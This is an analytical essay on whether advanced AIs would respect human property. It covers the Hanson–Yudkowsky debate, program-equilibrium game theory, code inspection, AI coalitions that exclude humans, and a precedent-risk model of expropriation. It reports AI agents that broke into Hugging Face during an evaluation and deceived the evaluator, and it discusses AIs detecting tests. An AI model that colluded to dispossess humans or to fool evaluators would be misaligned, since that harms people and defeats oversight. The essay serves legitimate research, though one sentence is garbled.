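In the example, the AI gains a tenth of a meal each day by trading with Ana. It would gain 20 meals a day, two hundred times as much, by taking her property. An AI can therefore benefit from trade and still prefer theft.

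In 2024, Yudkowsky made a similar point against people who thought superintelligences would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a gap for Earth would lose only that fraction of the energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not hand it over just because someone wanted it. Nor would he trade it for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky added that comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but people could send them to the glue factory if their work was worth less than their hay.

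This is a good reply to anyone who relies on trade alone, but a weaker one to Hanson. He had used horses himself in 2010 to illustrate how badly a group can do when it cannot earn subsistence, but horses, unlike humans, do not own fields or shares. Arnault may refuse to give a stranger $77, but he also does not take $77 from strangers, partly because of the law. On Hanson's view, humans would be asking the AIs not to take what humans already owned. Yudkowsky's argument applies fully if the AIs have no law that covers humans, or if their courts do not recognise a claim to sunlight.

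### AIs as a younger generation

The philosopher David Chalmers warned in a paper on superintelligence that powerful AIs with the wrong values would probably bring disaster. Hanson's reply, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), compared the conflict between humans and such AIs to the one between old and young. Older people lose their strength, and later generations tend to be more capable than earlier ones. In modern economies, people therefore save in middle age and live in old age on what others have promised them. Hanson noted that in rich countries even non-relatives usually keep these promises, though crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes reduce what the old receive.

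Hanson wanted courts to enforce retirement and bequest contracts strictly. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a blog post about the paper, he again argued that if such contracts were deeply entrenched, later generations would be reluctant to break them for fear of weakening contract law as a whole. He thought this approach would be much easier and safer than trying to prove that every future AI would have benign values.

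Chalmers objected that AIs would differ from humans in power far more than the young differ from the old. He doubted that humans would have enough to pay them, or that the AIs would have much incentive to respect human law. Hanson answered in *When Is “Soon”?* that such a gap makes sense if one machine suddenly outgrows everyone, but much less if civilisation speeds up. The next 300 years might bring as much change as the last 100,000, yet each generation could still be about as powerful as the one before it. Hanson saw no reason these generations could not manage their conflicts as earlier ones had.

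If each generation of AIs is twice as capable as the last, neighbouring generations can deal with each other on fairly equal terms, but after twenty generations the newest AIs are about a million times as capable as the first. Humans who had lived through all twenty would still have property for the newest AIs to take, whereas in human history people from twenty generations back were long dead. Hanson tried to address this with a thought experiment in which people preserve some brains in plastic and revive them over the next thousand generations. He doubted that reviving them would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable. But no society has tried this, and the revived people would be the same species as their hosts, unlike humans living among AIs.

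The comparison works best for pensions. Strangers keep paying a pensioner, however frail she is, because she has a legal claim to the money. Humans who had saved before AIs overtook them would have a similar claim.

The comparison with pensioners works less well in other respects. Most workers have parents or grandparents they would not want anyone to rob. Pensioners are also roughly as intelligent as workers, so they can vote, go to court and often tell when someone is cheating them, while humans might not be able to follow what much faster AIs were doing. Workers who abolished pensions would also lose their own when they grew old, whereas AIs would never become human.

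An AI could itself become obsolete, however. If new models overtake old ones every few months, an AI might soon need others to respect its savings even though it can no longer compete. It would then have a reason to support protection for weak owners. Whether this helps humans depends on whether AIs can protect their older models without also protecting humans.

Hanson once compared humanity's future to retirement in a talk to about 70 retired people at his university. In *Retiring Humans*, he reported that they were especially able to appreciate the analogy, but that many still thought only empathy stopped others from killing retirees and taking their property. He thought they were overlooking the economic reasons people don't do this.

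Grace agreed that the safety of the elderly is poor evidence for the power of law, because most people would not want to rob them even if they could. She proposed looking at groups that many people would be willing to rob, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that societies often treat such groups terribly but usually much better than they would without law, though she had not looked into this much.

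The law's treatment of the dead is an awkward case for Hanson's argument. In his 2012 paper, he admitted that people might pay their descendants to keep up old loyalties, but that courts enforce few such contracts because they dislike the idea of "dead hands" controlling the future. Contract law has survived this, so later generations can apparently refuse to enforce some of their ancestors' wishes without endangering all other contracts.

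### Whether shared values would be better than trade

Grace also objected that trade is a poor substitute for shared values, because an AI that wants you to be happy will help you without wanting anything in return. She asked readers to compare what they could gain by trading with the world economy to what they could gain if the economy's greatest wish were to please them.

She pointed out that you and an AI can have "shared values" and still be competitors, for example if you both want computing power for yourselves. An AI that wants *you* to have the computing power would help you. In the earlier example, the law lets Ana keep her 20.9 meals a day, but an AI that cared about her could also feed her if she owned nothing.

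Hanson's argument does not show that trade would be as good as this. It is stronger on which arrangement people could bring about, and here Grace largely agreed with him. She argued that it is hard to predict what a much more intelligent creature will do, and therefore hard to tell from its behaviour whether it has the values its maker claims. It is easier to detect whether it has broken a simple rule. For example, it takes some effort to find out whether a company has given its workers proper toilet breaks, but it is virtually impossible to find out whether its decisions about breaks are the best possible by some agreed set of values.

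Grace also pointed out that whoever built an AI, rather than "we", would choose its values, and that nearly everyone else would have to trust that person's judgement, goodness and competence.

One reader told Hanson that solving the problem of values would give humans everything, while keeping the peace would give them only a small share. Hanson replied that people have tried to change the values of powerful foreigners through education and propaganda, but that law, trade and treaties have done far more to keep the peace. Another reader objected that foreigners already have values of their own, whereas people create AIs and might have more success shaping their values, as parents do with children. Hanson said that the disagreement was about emphasis and that both approaches could help.

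Grace thought that if the first AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any say in what it did, its values might matter most. But she expected the rest of humanity to keep a say, so she thought rules would be more important.

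## Yudkowsky's case that AIs could agree among themselves to exclude humans

Yudkowsky agreed that AIs could keep rules among themselves, and he expected them to be much better at it than humans are. This worried him, because AIs that could keep any agreement they liked could also keep one that excluded humans. He made the case in two short comments, one under Hanson's "Wrapping Up" on 7 December 2008 and the other under "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?" two days later.

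### The two comments

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson had attributed large-scale human cooperation mainly to institutions. Yudkowsky thought this left out conscience. Humans evolved a sense of honour and group morality that makes them keep their word to trading partners even when they would gain by cheating. Without it, he wrote, the economy would fall apart or at least need vastly more policing. In some failed states, the police routinely stop buses to collect bribes. Wholly selfish police would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies, unless they expected to collect more bribes from the same people later.

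AIs with no inborn regard for people would feel no such restraint towards humans. As a group, they would also have far surpassed humans. Yudkowsky described humans in this situation as slow as statues, defenceless and contributing nothing. He thought all the AIs would gain a great deal by excluding humans from the system, and would find it trivially easy to agree to do so.

Hanson answered that AIs might not be wholly selfish, that they would need institutions, and that they would find it hard to exterminate humans while keeping those institutions intact.

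In "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", Hanson wrote that economists usually model people as selfish, immortal, all-knowing and able to enforce every deal perfectly. To a first approximation, he said, an economist can't tell whether the agents in such a model are humans or AIs. He added that economists think they understand how selfish creatures cooperate. Such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing, but a global economy could survive. Hanson thought this point was important because selfishness seemed to be why Yudkowsky feared even a distributed takeoff.

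Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking about selfish creatures with a human's limited attention. An investor with money in fifty companies can't watch them all and may never learn that her adviser takes a commission for recommending bad ones. An AI could monitor all fifty at once and read the adviser's source code. Yudkowsky wrote that AIs resemble economic agents more closely than humans do, apart from their ability to expand and redesign their own minds. He feared a distributed takeoff because the AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

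Hanson had himself suggested, in the same post, that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to show that they were committed to an action or honest about a belief. An AI might first deceive itself, so that others would find it sincerely held a false belief, but he thought AIs could deal with this by keeping records of where their beliefs came from. He saw revealing their minds as one more way for AIs to make deals, and did not conclude that they would use it against humans. His last comment in the thread was about how fast AIs could improve, and he did not answer the point about legal systems there.

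If AIs can verify each other's promises by inspection, they can keep a promise to rob humans or, equally well, a promise to punish any AI that robs one. Inspection alone therefore does not favour either man's conclusion. Yudkowsky expects the first promise because he thinks humans would have little to offer, little means of defence and no AIs that cared about them.

Yudkowsky may have overstated how much the AIs would gain, since robbing humans who owned only 1% of the world's wealth would add little to what the AIs already had. The AIs would gain much more by robbing humans early on, while humans still owned nearly everything, but this would also be harder because humans would still run the armies and power stations.

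Even a small gain might be worth taking if the risk were low enough. In the earlier example, robbing such humans was worthwhile only if the risk of the legal order collapsing as a result was below 2%. Much of that risk comes from AIs wondering whether they will be robbed next. If the AIs could read one another's programs and find no plan to rob fellow AIs, the risk might fall below 2%.

### How two programs can trust each other

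In *code inspection*, agents read each other's programs to check whether they can rely on a promise. Game theorists have worked out how this could replace a court in simple cases.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, meet only once. At the same time, each must choose either to cooperate by leaving the other's data centre alone or to defect by attacking it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below.

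| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by defecting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get nothing, although each would have had 2 points if both had cooperated. A court could solve the problem by fining anyone who defects.

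In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. One simple program that does well cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players hand in this program, each copy compares the two texts, finds that they match and cooperates, so both players get 2. Now suppose B secretly prefers to attack and hands in a program that always defects. The texts no longer match, so A's program defects too and B gets 0. Any other replacement would also fail to match, and B would get at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

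Comparing texts counts even harmless differences as mismatches. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that the program would defect against a copy of itself with an added comment, a note for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. AIs from two different companies would never match.

Yudkowsky and five co-authors described a sturdier approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A program that would defect against FairBot can't exploit it, because there is no valid proof that such a program will cooperate.

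Two FairBots will also cooperate with each other, although this is less obvious because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain how this follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if you can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, you can prove the statement itself.

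Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. The programs can therefore prove that if the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove the statement itself, so they both cooperate. This works even if the two programs have completely different texts.

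A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Duclaux and colleagues study a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, it still cooperates with a copy of itself.

They also showed that this program defects against its more trusting mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and the trusting program gets −1.

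This result puts humans at a disadvantage because they have no source code to hand over. An AI that cooperated only on proof would defect against a person even if she meant to keep her word. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and national constitutions among the commitments that can serve as a program, and people could make promises through those. A person could also entrust her savings to an AI with readable code and let it bargain for her, but she would have to rely on someone else's account of what the code did.

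### Building a joint successor

Wei Dai, a programmer who took part in the same online discussions, proposed that two AIs could settle their differences more drastically, by merging. They would build a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals.

Suppose one AI, A, wants paperclips and another, B, wants staples. They are close to a war that would destroy a fifth of their combined resources. A has a 60% chance of winning, and the winner would take whatever is left. On average, war would leave A with 48% of today's resources and B with 32%. If each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, both would prefer to war a successor that spent 60% of the resources on paperclips and 40% on staples.

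The two AIs would first agree on a design with those goals. They would then build the successor where both could watch, and each would check the parts as they went in. Finally, both would hand over everything they owned to it. A would not need to know what B's old program had really been doing, as long as B kept nothing back. An AI could still cheat by keeping a hidden weapons factory.

Merging would weaken Hanson's premise that AIs with conflicting aims would need institutions to keep the peace. Once all the powerful AIs had merged, their successor would be a singleton, with no rivals left to have legal disputes with. This could happen even after a distributed takeoff in which no AI ever got ahead.

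Whether the successor treated humans well would depend on the compromise. In the example, each AI's share reflects its chance of winning a war, so humans with no chance of winning would get nothing. But if B wanted humans to flourish and would spend a twentieth of its share on them, the successor would devote 2% of all resources to human welfare. Hanson's question about whether every AI must be selfish therefore matters a great deal, because a minority that cared about people could secure some resources for them, provided it had enough power that the others needed its agreement.

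### Yudkowsky's version of 2022

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and thought they would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humans. Humans could not join whatever scheme the superintelligences used to coordinate, he argued, for example because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also expected that plans to play AIs off against each other would fail once the AIs could reason about one another's code.

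In 2008, Yudkowsky stressed that humans would be slow and useless to the AIs. His later argument adds that humans could not check whether an AI was keeping its side of a bargain. Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that fits this situation. It concerns a player who can change what its program does without the other player noticing. In any equilibrium where each player settles on one program, that player acts as it would if nobody could read any code, so it defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

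This applies to a human who must deal with an AI alone. Hanson's humans would live among many AIs, some of which could read a dishonest AI's code or at least notice that it had emptied a human's account. The victim would not need to understand the code herself if the other AIs were willing to punish the theft. The theorem is about two players, so it doesn't show whether the other AIs would be willing.

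### From source code to trained networks

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, and a person can read them. Modern AIs are mostly neural networks, which consist of enormous numbers of numerical settings adjusted by training. Lin and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using program equilibrium in practice. One network can't interpret much of another's settings, and very different settings can produce the same behaviour. Even with ordinary source code, no general method can predict how every possible program will behave.

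An AI would also have to prove which program it was running. Suppose A shows B a file containing an honest program. B studies it and is satisfied, but A is running something else. To rule this out, B might need its own inspectors in A's data centres, and they would have to keep watching after the deal, since A could switch programs the next day.

Instead of reading A's program, B could run it in thousands of invented situations and see what it did. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this deters cheating only if A can't tell a test from a real situation. They note that developers already face this problem with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

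Yudkowsky was talking about AIs far more capable than today's, which might be able to read each other's networks or redesign themselves to be readable. They might not need to inspect each other perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs, giving each program only a hint about which of the eight it was facing. They varied how much uncertainty the hint removed and how sure a program had to be before it cooperated.

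When programs needed to be 80% sure, and the hints reflected how the other program behaved, removing 47% of the uncertainty led to universal defection, but removing 48% led every simulated population to full cooperation. Removing 14% was enough when programs needed to be only 50% sure, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. These figures depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption there is no single threshold, though high transparency still leads to cooperation. The programs also knew which eight programs they might meet, whereas an AI facing a stranger would have no such list.

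Some AIs have coordinated without formal proofs of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues mention the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. The agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

### Experiments with readable programs

Early attempts to make programs read each other's source code did not go well. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each program received its opponent's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

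Language models can do better, because they can read code they have never seen and describe roughly what it does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish.

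An error rate of one in eight would be alarming in a treaty between AIs that could destroy each other. The test was also easier than the real task, because the opponent was fixed and the program's author was not trying to fool the reader. But o4-mini is a 2025 model, and later models are much better at programming.

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs as well. Two agents, both running on the model Kimi-K2, each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. They then saw each other's code and the results and wrote new programs, repeating this ten times. The programs could also read each other while they ran. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game,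 where players move around a grid and can gain by taking coins that belong to the other.

The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead a reader. They took limited advantage of the cooperative agents. The researchers also calculated which types would spread if higher-scoring agents became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

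Being able to read each other's code contributed less to these results than one might expect. The programs examined each other's code most in the first of the ten games and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs that responded to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. This strategy works because the players meet for ten rounds, and it would not help two AIs that had only one chance to attack.

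Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, studied cooperation between selfish agents that cannot read each other's code. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the games were played once with no further arrangements, the recent models nearly always defected. The researchers then tried several ways of making cooperation in each model's own interest. The table gives the average result on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after higher-scoring models had displaced the rest.

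| Arrangement | All six models | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| A single game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who choose to use it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what players do | 80% | nearly 100% |

The models proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices. This supports Hanson's claim that selfish agents can cooperate if they have reliable institutions. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that AIs could cooperate without a sense of honour. But the experimenters' software enforced every contract, so the models could not break one and did not have to build or defend the enforcing institution themselves.

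None of these games included a weak outsider whom the players could agree to rob. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that future experiments with more players could study alliances of two against a third.

Glass's tournament gives some idea of how agents that can read each other might treat someone who does not fight back. It used nine strategies written in plain English. In each round, one player had 60 units and could split them equally with another player or keep them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the first player would do. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with Claude in at least 96% of them.

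Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, won. Selfish, which always takes, came last. Generous, which shares with everyone, came second to last because several strategies that cooperated with each other took from it. One of these was Cooperation Coalition, which finished just behind Mirror and takes from Generous to punish it for helping exploiters. Chivalry instead takes from anyone who would take from Generous.

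Glass then modelled a population in which successful strategies became much more common, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. In about 80% of cases, Cooperation Coalition flourished and Generous died out. In the other 20%, Chivalry became common enough for Generous to survive. This required Chivalry to have a larger starting share than Cooperation Coalition, for example roughly 23% of the population if Cooperation Coalition began with 10%.

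So agents that read each other's strategies can cooperate among themselves and either rob the harmless or protect them. The comparison with humans is loose. Generous has as much to share as anyone else and loses out because of its own policy, whereas Yudkowsky's humans have little to offer and no way to defend themselves. Still, the protectors mattered more than Generous's own strength, because anyone who robbed Generous gained a little but lost about five times as much for each protector that then refused to share. By Glass's calculation, robbery brought a net gain only if there were more than about five generous players for every protector.

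## Can a legal order drop one group and keep working?

Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to arguing directly about exclusion on 9 December 2008, under a post called "Two Visions of Heritage". Hanson expected some people to survive into the far future as emulations, "ancients living on the margins" of a much richer world. They would produce nothing that newer minds wanted, so they would have to rely on old property claims. He thought the newer minds would honour some of these claims and ignore others.

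Hanson imagined a few consortiums that own every word and charge for each use, as an example of a claim that nobody would honour. No country has such a system, partly because nobody would enforce it. He likewise didn't expect anyone to enforce a system that gave most future income to a few ancients. But he thought future people would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, "just to keep peace among future folks". In such a rich world, even a tiny fraction of total income would be plenty to live on.

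Yudkowsky asked Hanson to walk through the first case, in which a legacy legal system gave a few ancients most of the capital. He wanted to know exactly what the poor majority of AIs would be thinking as they rejected that system, and how they would replace it. These questions are hard for Hanson because AIs that can cancel a large claim and keep trading with each other might be able to cancel a small one in the same way. Hanson answered only that he would consider writing a post about "rebellion against legacies".

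Hanson may have come closest to writing it eight years later, in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016). There he again compared humans to retirees and hoped that ems would leave them in peace. He thought the main danger was war or revolution among the ems, who might run a thousand times faster than people and so fit a few thousand years of history into a few calendar years. Old ems who had retired to run slowly and cheaply would face the same danger, and he expected them to be humans' allies in keeping em society stable.

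This explains who might oppose a rebellion, but not how the rebels would decide which claims to cancel. Hanson also conceded that if AIs other than ems replaced humans directly, they would be more likely to replace existing social arrangements wholesale with ones that suited them better.

### A model of precedent risk

A simple model shows why AIs might cancel large claims and respect small ones. It is only an illustration, and neither man used it.

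Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize everything humans own and divide it in proportion to what each AI already has, every AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But the AIs have now shown that they will rob a group of owners, and they might do it again. *Precedent risk*, written *q*, is the added chance that an AI that helps expropriate one group is later expropriated itself. Suppose an expropriated AI loses everything.

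On average, an AI that joins in ends up with (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times its original wealth. If it is risk-neutral, it gains only when *q* is below *h*.

| Human share of all wealth (*h*) | What an AI with 100 units has after the seizure | Seizure pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 1% |
| 10% | 111 | 10% |
| 50% | 200 | 50% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 90% |

When humans own 1% of the wealth, the AI gains about one unit by seizing it, which isn't worth a 2% chance of losing all 101. When humans own half, seizing their share doubles the AI's wealth, so it should accept even a 40% chance of ruin. If *q*, the chance of ruin, is 10%, the AI should leave a 1% share alone and seize a 90% share, much as Hanson predicted for the ancients.

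Hanson's argument therefore works only if *h* is small and *q* is appreciable. Code inspection, as Yudkowsky imagined it, would drive *q* towards zero. If it brought *q* down to 0.1%, the AIs would gain by seizing even a 1% share.

Very small claims might survive this. If energy were the only form of wealth and humans owned just the sunlight that reaches Earth, the AIs would gain by taking it only if they got *q* below half a billionth, which would be hard for any inspection to achieve. But such a weak motive to spare the sunlight could easily be outweighed by something else, such as the inconvenience of building around the Earth.

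Several changes to the model favour Hanson. An AI might dislike risk. Suppose it values each doubling of its wealth equally and would lose 90% of its wealth if it were the next target. It would then refuse to help seize a 1% share if *q* were above 0.44%, whereas a risk-neutral AI facing the same loss would accept up to 1.1%. The seizure might also do damage. If fighting or a later fall in investment cost the AIs 1% of their own wealth, they would gain nothing by taking a 1% share, even if *q* were zero. A long-lived AI also has to add up the risk over its whole future, and an extra risk of one in ten thousand each year comes to about 1% over a century.

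Robbery is more attractive if a few AIs keep the proceeds, rather than all the AIs sharing them as assumed so far. A small coalition that owns 1% of the world's wealth would double its wealth by taking the humans' 1%, so it should go ahead unless *q* is above 50%. But the other AIs would get nothing, so they would have more reason to stop it.

### Who might be next

*q* depends on whom the AIs would expect to be robbed after the humans. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues in detail that *q* would be large. Alaska's property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't partly because of fellow feeling but mainly because of fear, since everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and many would stop working and investing.

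Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans. AIs that did all the useful work could decide to rob only owners who produced nothing, and an AI with a job would have no reason to worry about being robbed too.

Assadi replied that the AI may not always have a job. If it expects to become obsolete and live on its savings, it should not want a rule that lets others rob those who don't work.

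This reply assumes that AIs keep improving. Filan imagined a time when the best AIs, which do 60% of the work, know that nothing will ever replace them. Assadi thought they might still leave humans alone, because the AIs doing the other 40% could become frightened and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple work, so the winners would have to build more of them. They agreed that how easy it would be to destroy the computers was an open question.

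All of these replies assume that the AIs would rob *unproductive* owners. They might instead rob *biological* owners, a group that no AI would ever belong to, however obsolete it became. Assadi asks why AIs would divide the groups that way. He argues that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that coalitions containing both humans and AIs would be just as natural.

It might also be hard to say who is on which side. Filan counts an emulation of a human as a human, but an emulation runs on a computer, as an AI does. Many human assets would be shares in companies that employ AIs or buy from them. An AI that was sure of its own safety might still object if seizing human assets ruined its customers.

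An ageing AI would also want to know whether its successors would keep to the rule. Inspecting code helps less with successors than with equals. The AI can read its rivals' programs today, but nobody has written its successors yet, and once they exist they may be too complicated for it to understand. It might ask for an enforcer that all the parties design together, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. He notes that one party could hide a back door in it and that less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect it properly. Obsolete AIs would have the same problem as humans, which gives them a better reason to defend human property than humans' current usefulness does.

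Even if robbing humans is a bad bet for most AIs, a few may do it anyway. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting an expropriation, and that the others would have less reason to hold back once one had started. If 200 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would start an expropriation is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the AIs might police each other.

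### When one group is robbed and another stands by

A system of mutual policing can fail even when everyone would benefit from it. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Weingast (1997) modelled the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Democracy is stable only if it is in officials' own interest to respect the limits on their power. This is difficult to achieve because citizens are in different positions, and a breach that hurts some may not affect others.

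An example with invented figures shows how a ruler can take advantage of this. A country has two groups, farmers and miners, who can overthrow the ruler only by acting together. The ruler takes 3 units from the miners. Each group would lose 1 unit by resisting, and if both resisted, the miners would get their 3 units back. The farmers would lose 1 unit and gain nothing, so they don't resist. The miners know they would fail alone, so they don't resist either. Courts and markets go on working for the farmers as before. To be safe, the ruler could also give the farmers a share of the 3 units.

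The farmers should resist if letting the ruler get away with it raises their own chance of losing 3 units by more than a third. They might also want the miners' help if that happens. Each group can protect itself by promising to defend the other. This will be easier if they agree in advance on what counts as a breach, such as any seizure without a trial.

If the miners are instead humans too weak to resist at all, and the farmers are AIs, the AIs lose one of the two reasons to help. They lose no future ally when someone robs the humans, because the humans could never have come to their aid.

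The other reason is that robbers who meet no resistance may try again. But they may conclude only that AIs don't defend *humans*. An attack on humans is a warning to AIs only if the AIs regard defending humans as part of their promise to defend each other, and expect other AIs to do the same. An AI that stands aside looks unreliable if they all expect this, but not if they all expect to defend only AIs. Either convention could last once established.

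The property system AIs use would therefore depend partly on history. Assadi argues that AIs will be better than people at some jobs and worse at others for a long time, and will work within human institutions during that time. When they surpass people at everything, they will still be relying on the property system they inherited. They could switch to a convention that covers only AIs, but only if enough of them switched together.

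### What happened to weaker owners in the past

Assadi supports his argument with historical cases. He selected them as an advocate, and some of them help the other side.

In the early nineteenth century, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could take the rest. The Cherokees did so, adopted a government similar to the American one, and had treaties with the federal government. In 1832, the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Andrew Jackson's administration nevertheless had the Cherokees removed to what is now Oklahoma, while Georgia gave their land to its own citizens by lottery.

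Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes had less reason to trust American promises and the wars against them became more costly. But these problems arose in dealings with other Native Americans, and white landowners did not start to doubt their own deeds. The legal order dropped one group and kept working for the majority, who could see that they were on the safe side of a racial line. AIs might feel equally safe if they robbed only humans. The comparison is imperfect because Jackson's policy was motivated in good part by racism, while the AIs in Yudkowsky's argument would rob humans simply because they would gain from it.

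Some weaker owners did better. Britain conquered India without confiscating everything, and Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He told the AXRP podcast that the Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because this made Mexico easier to run, and that an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning the country into pasture.

So conquerors do not always take everything. But in these cases the conquered people were useful as intermediaries or taxpayers, and humans might be neither to AIs. The 1948 date also suggests that usefulness mattered, since the British left India in 1947 and the princes soon lost their lands under a new government that did not need them.

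Assadi's example of an ice cream seller on a beach is closer to what Hanson had in mind. Amazon doesn't need the seller and is far better organised, but it doesn't take his cart, because both are subject to the same law and a state stronger than Amazon enforces it. If AIs were far stronger than any human government, the enforcers would have to be AIs too.

Assadi's clearest case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out is the British colonisation of Tasmania. Colonists killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants and moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, though Aboriginal descendants still live in Tasmania. Assadi stressed that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Filan suggested that the gap between humans and AIs would eventually be as large. Assadi answered that by then humans and AIs would have long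 shared a property system. That may help protect humans, but the Cherokees lost their land despite having treaties, farms and a favourable court ruling.

Assadi uses Soviet Russia to show how badly expropriation can damage an economy. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. There was also a civil war, so the policy did not cause all of the decline. More importantly, the Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone who owned or produced anything, so in the model's terms *q* was high for nearly everybody. The collapse is good evidence that economies need secure property, but weak evidence about what happens when one group loses its property and the rest feel safe.

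When a legal order drops one group, the remaining groups may be wrong to feel safe. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of whom belonged to his congregation. The regime was targeting a broader group than he had assumed. AIs would have to consider that whoever gets to define "human" can change the definition later. But many people in Niemöller's position never learned this lesson, and the risk of setting a dangerous precedent restrains only those who notice it.

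### Losing property by lawful means

The AIs in the model take everything at once, which is what would most likely alarm other owners. They could instead take property slowly and lawfully, somewhat as Jefferson's plan would have taken tribal land. As Assadi described it, the tribes would have sold most of their land under pressure, in return for ploughs and training, and kept perhaps a tenth. He called the plan economically rational but not fair. He also accepted that people might one day lose some, but not all, of their property to AIs.

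A tax could have the same effect. Suppose every landowner, human or AI, must pay 2% of the land's value each year. Working AIs pay out of their earnings. Humans who have no other income sell 2% of their land each year and, after 35 years, have about half of it left. The tax treats everyone alike, so it sets no precedent for robbing AIs.

Courts could also redefine what an owner owns. A judge might rule that the deed to a field does not include the sunlight that falls on it. This would ruin a farmer but might not affect an AI that buys its power under contract.

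Humans could try to vote such measures down. But in his 2016 essay, Hanson predicts that em democracies would probably weight votes by speed, so a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would have a thousand times the vote. If humans and ems shared a constitution with this rule, eight million ems at that speed could match the votes of eight billion people.

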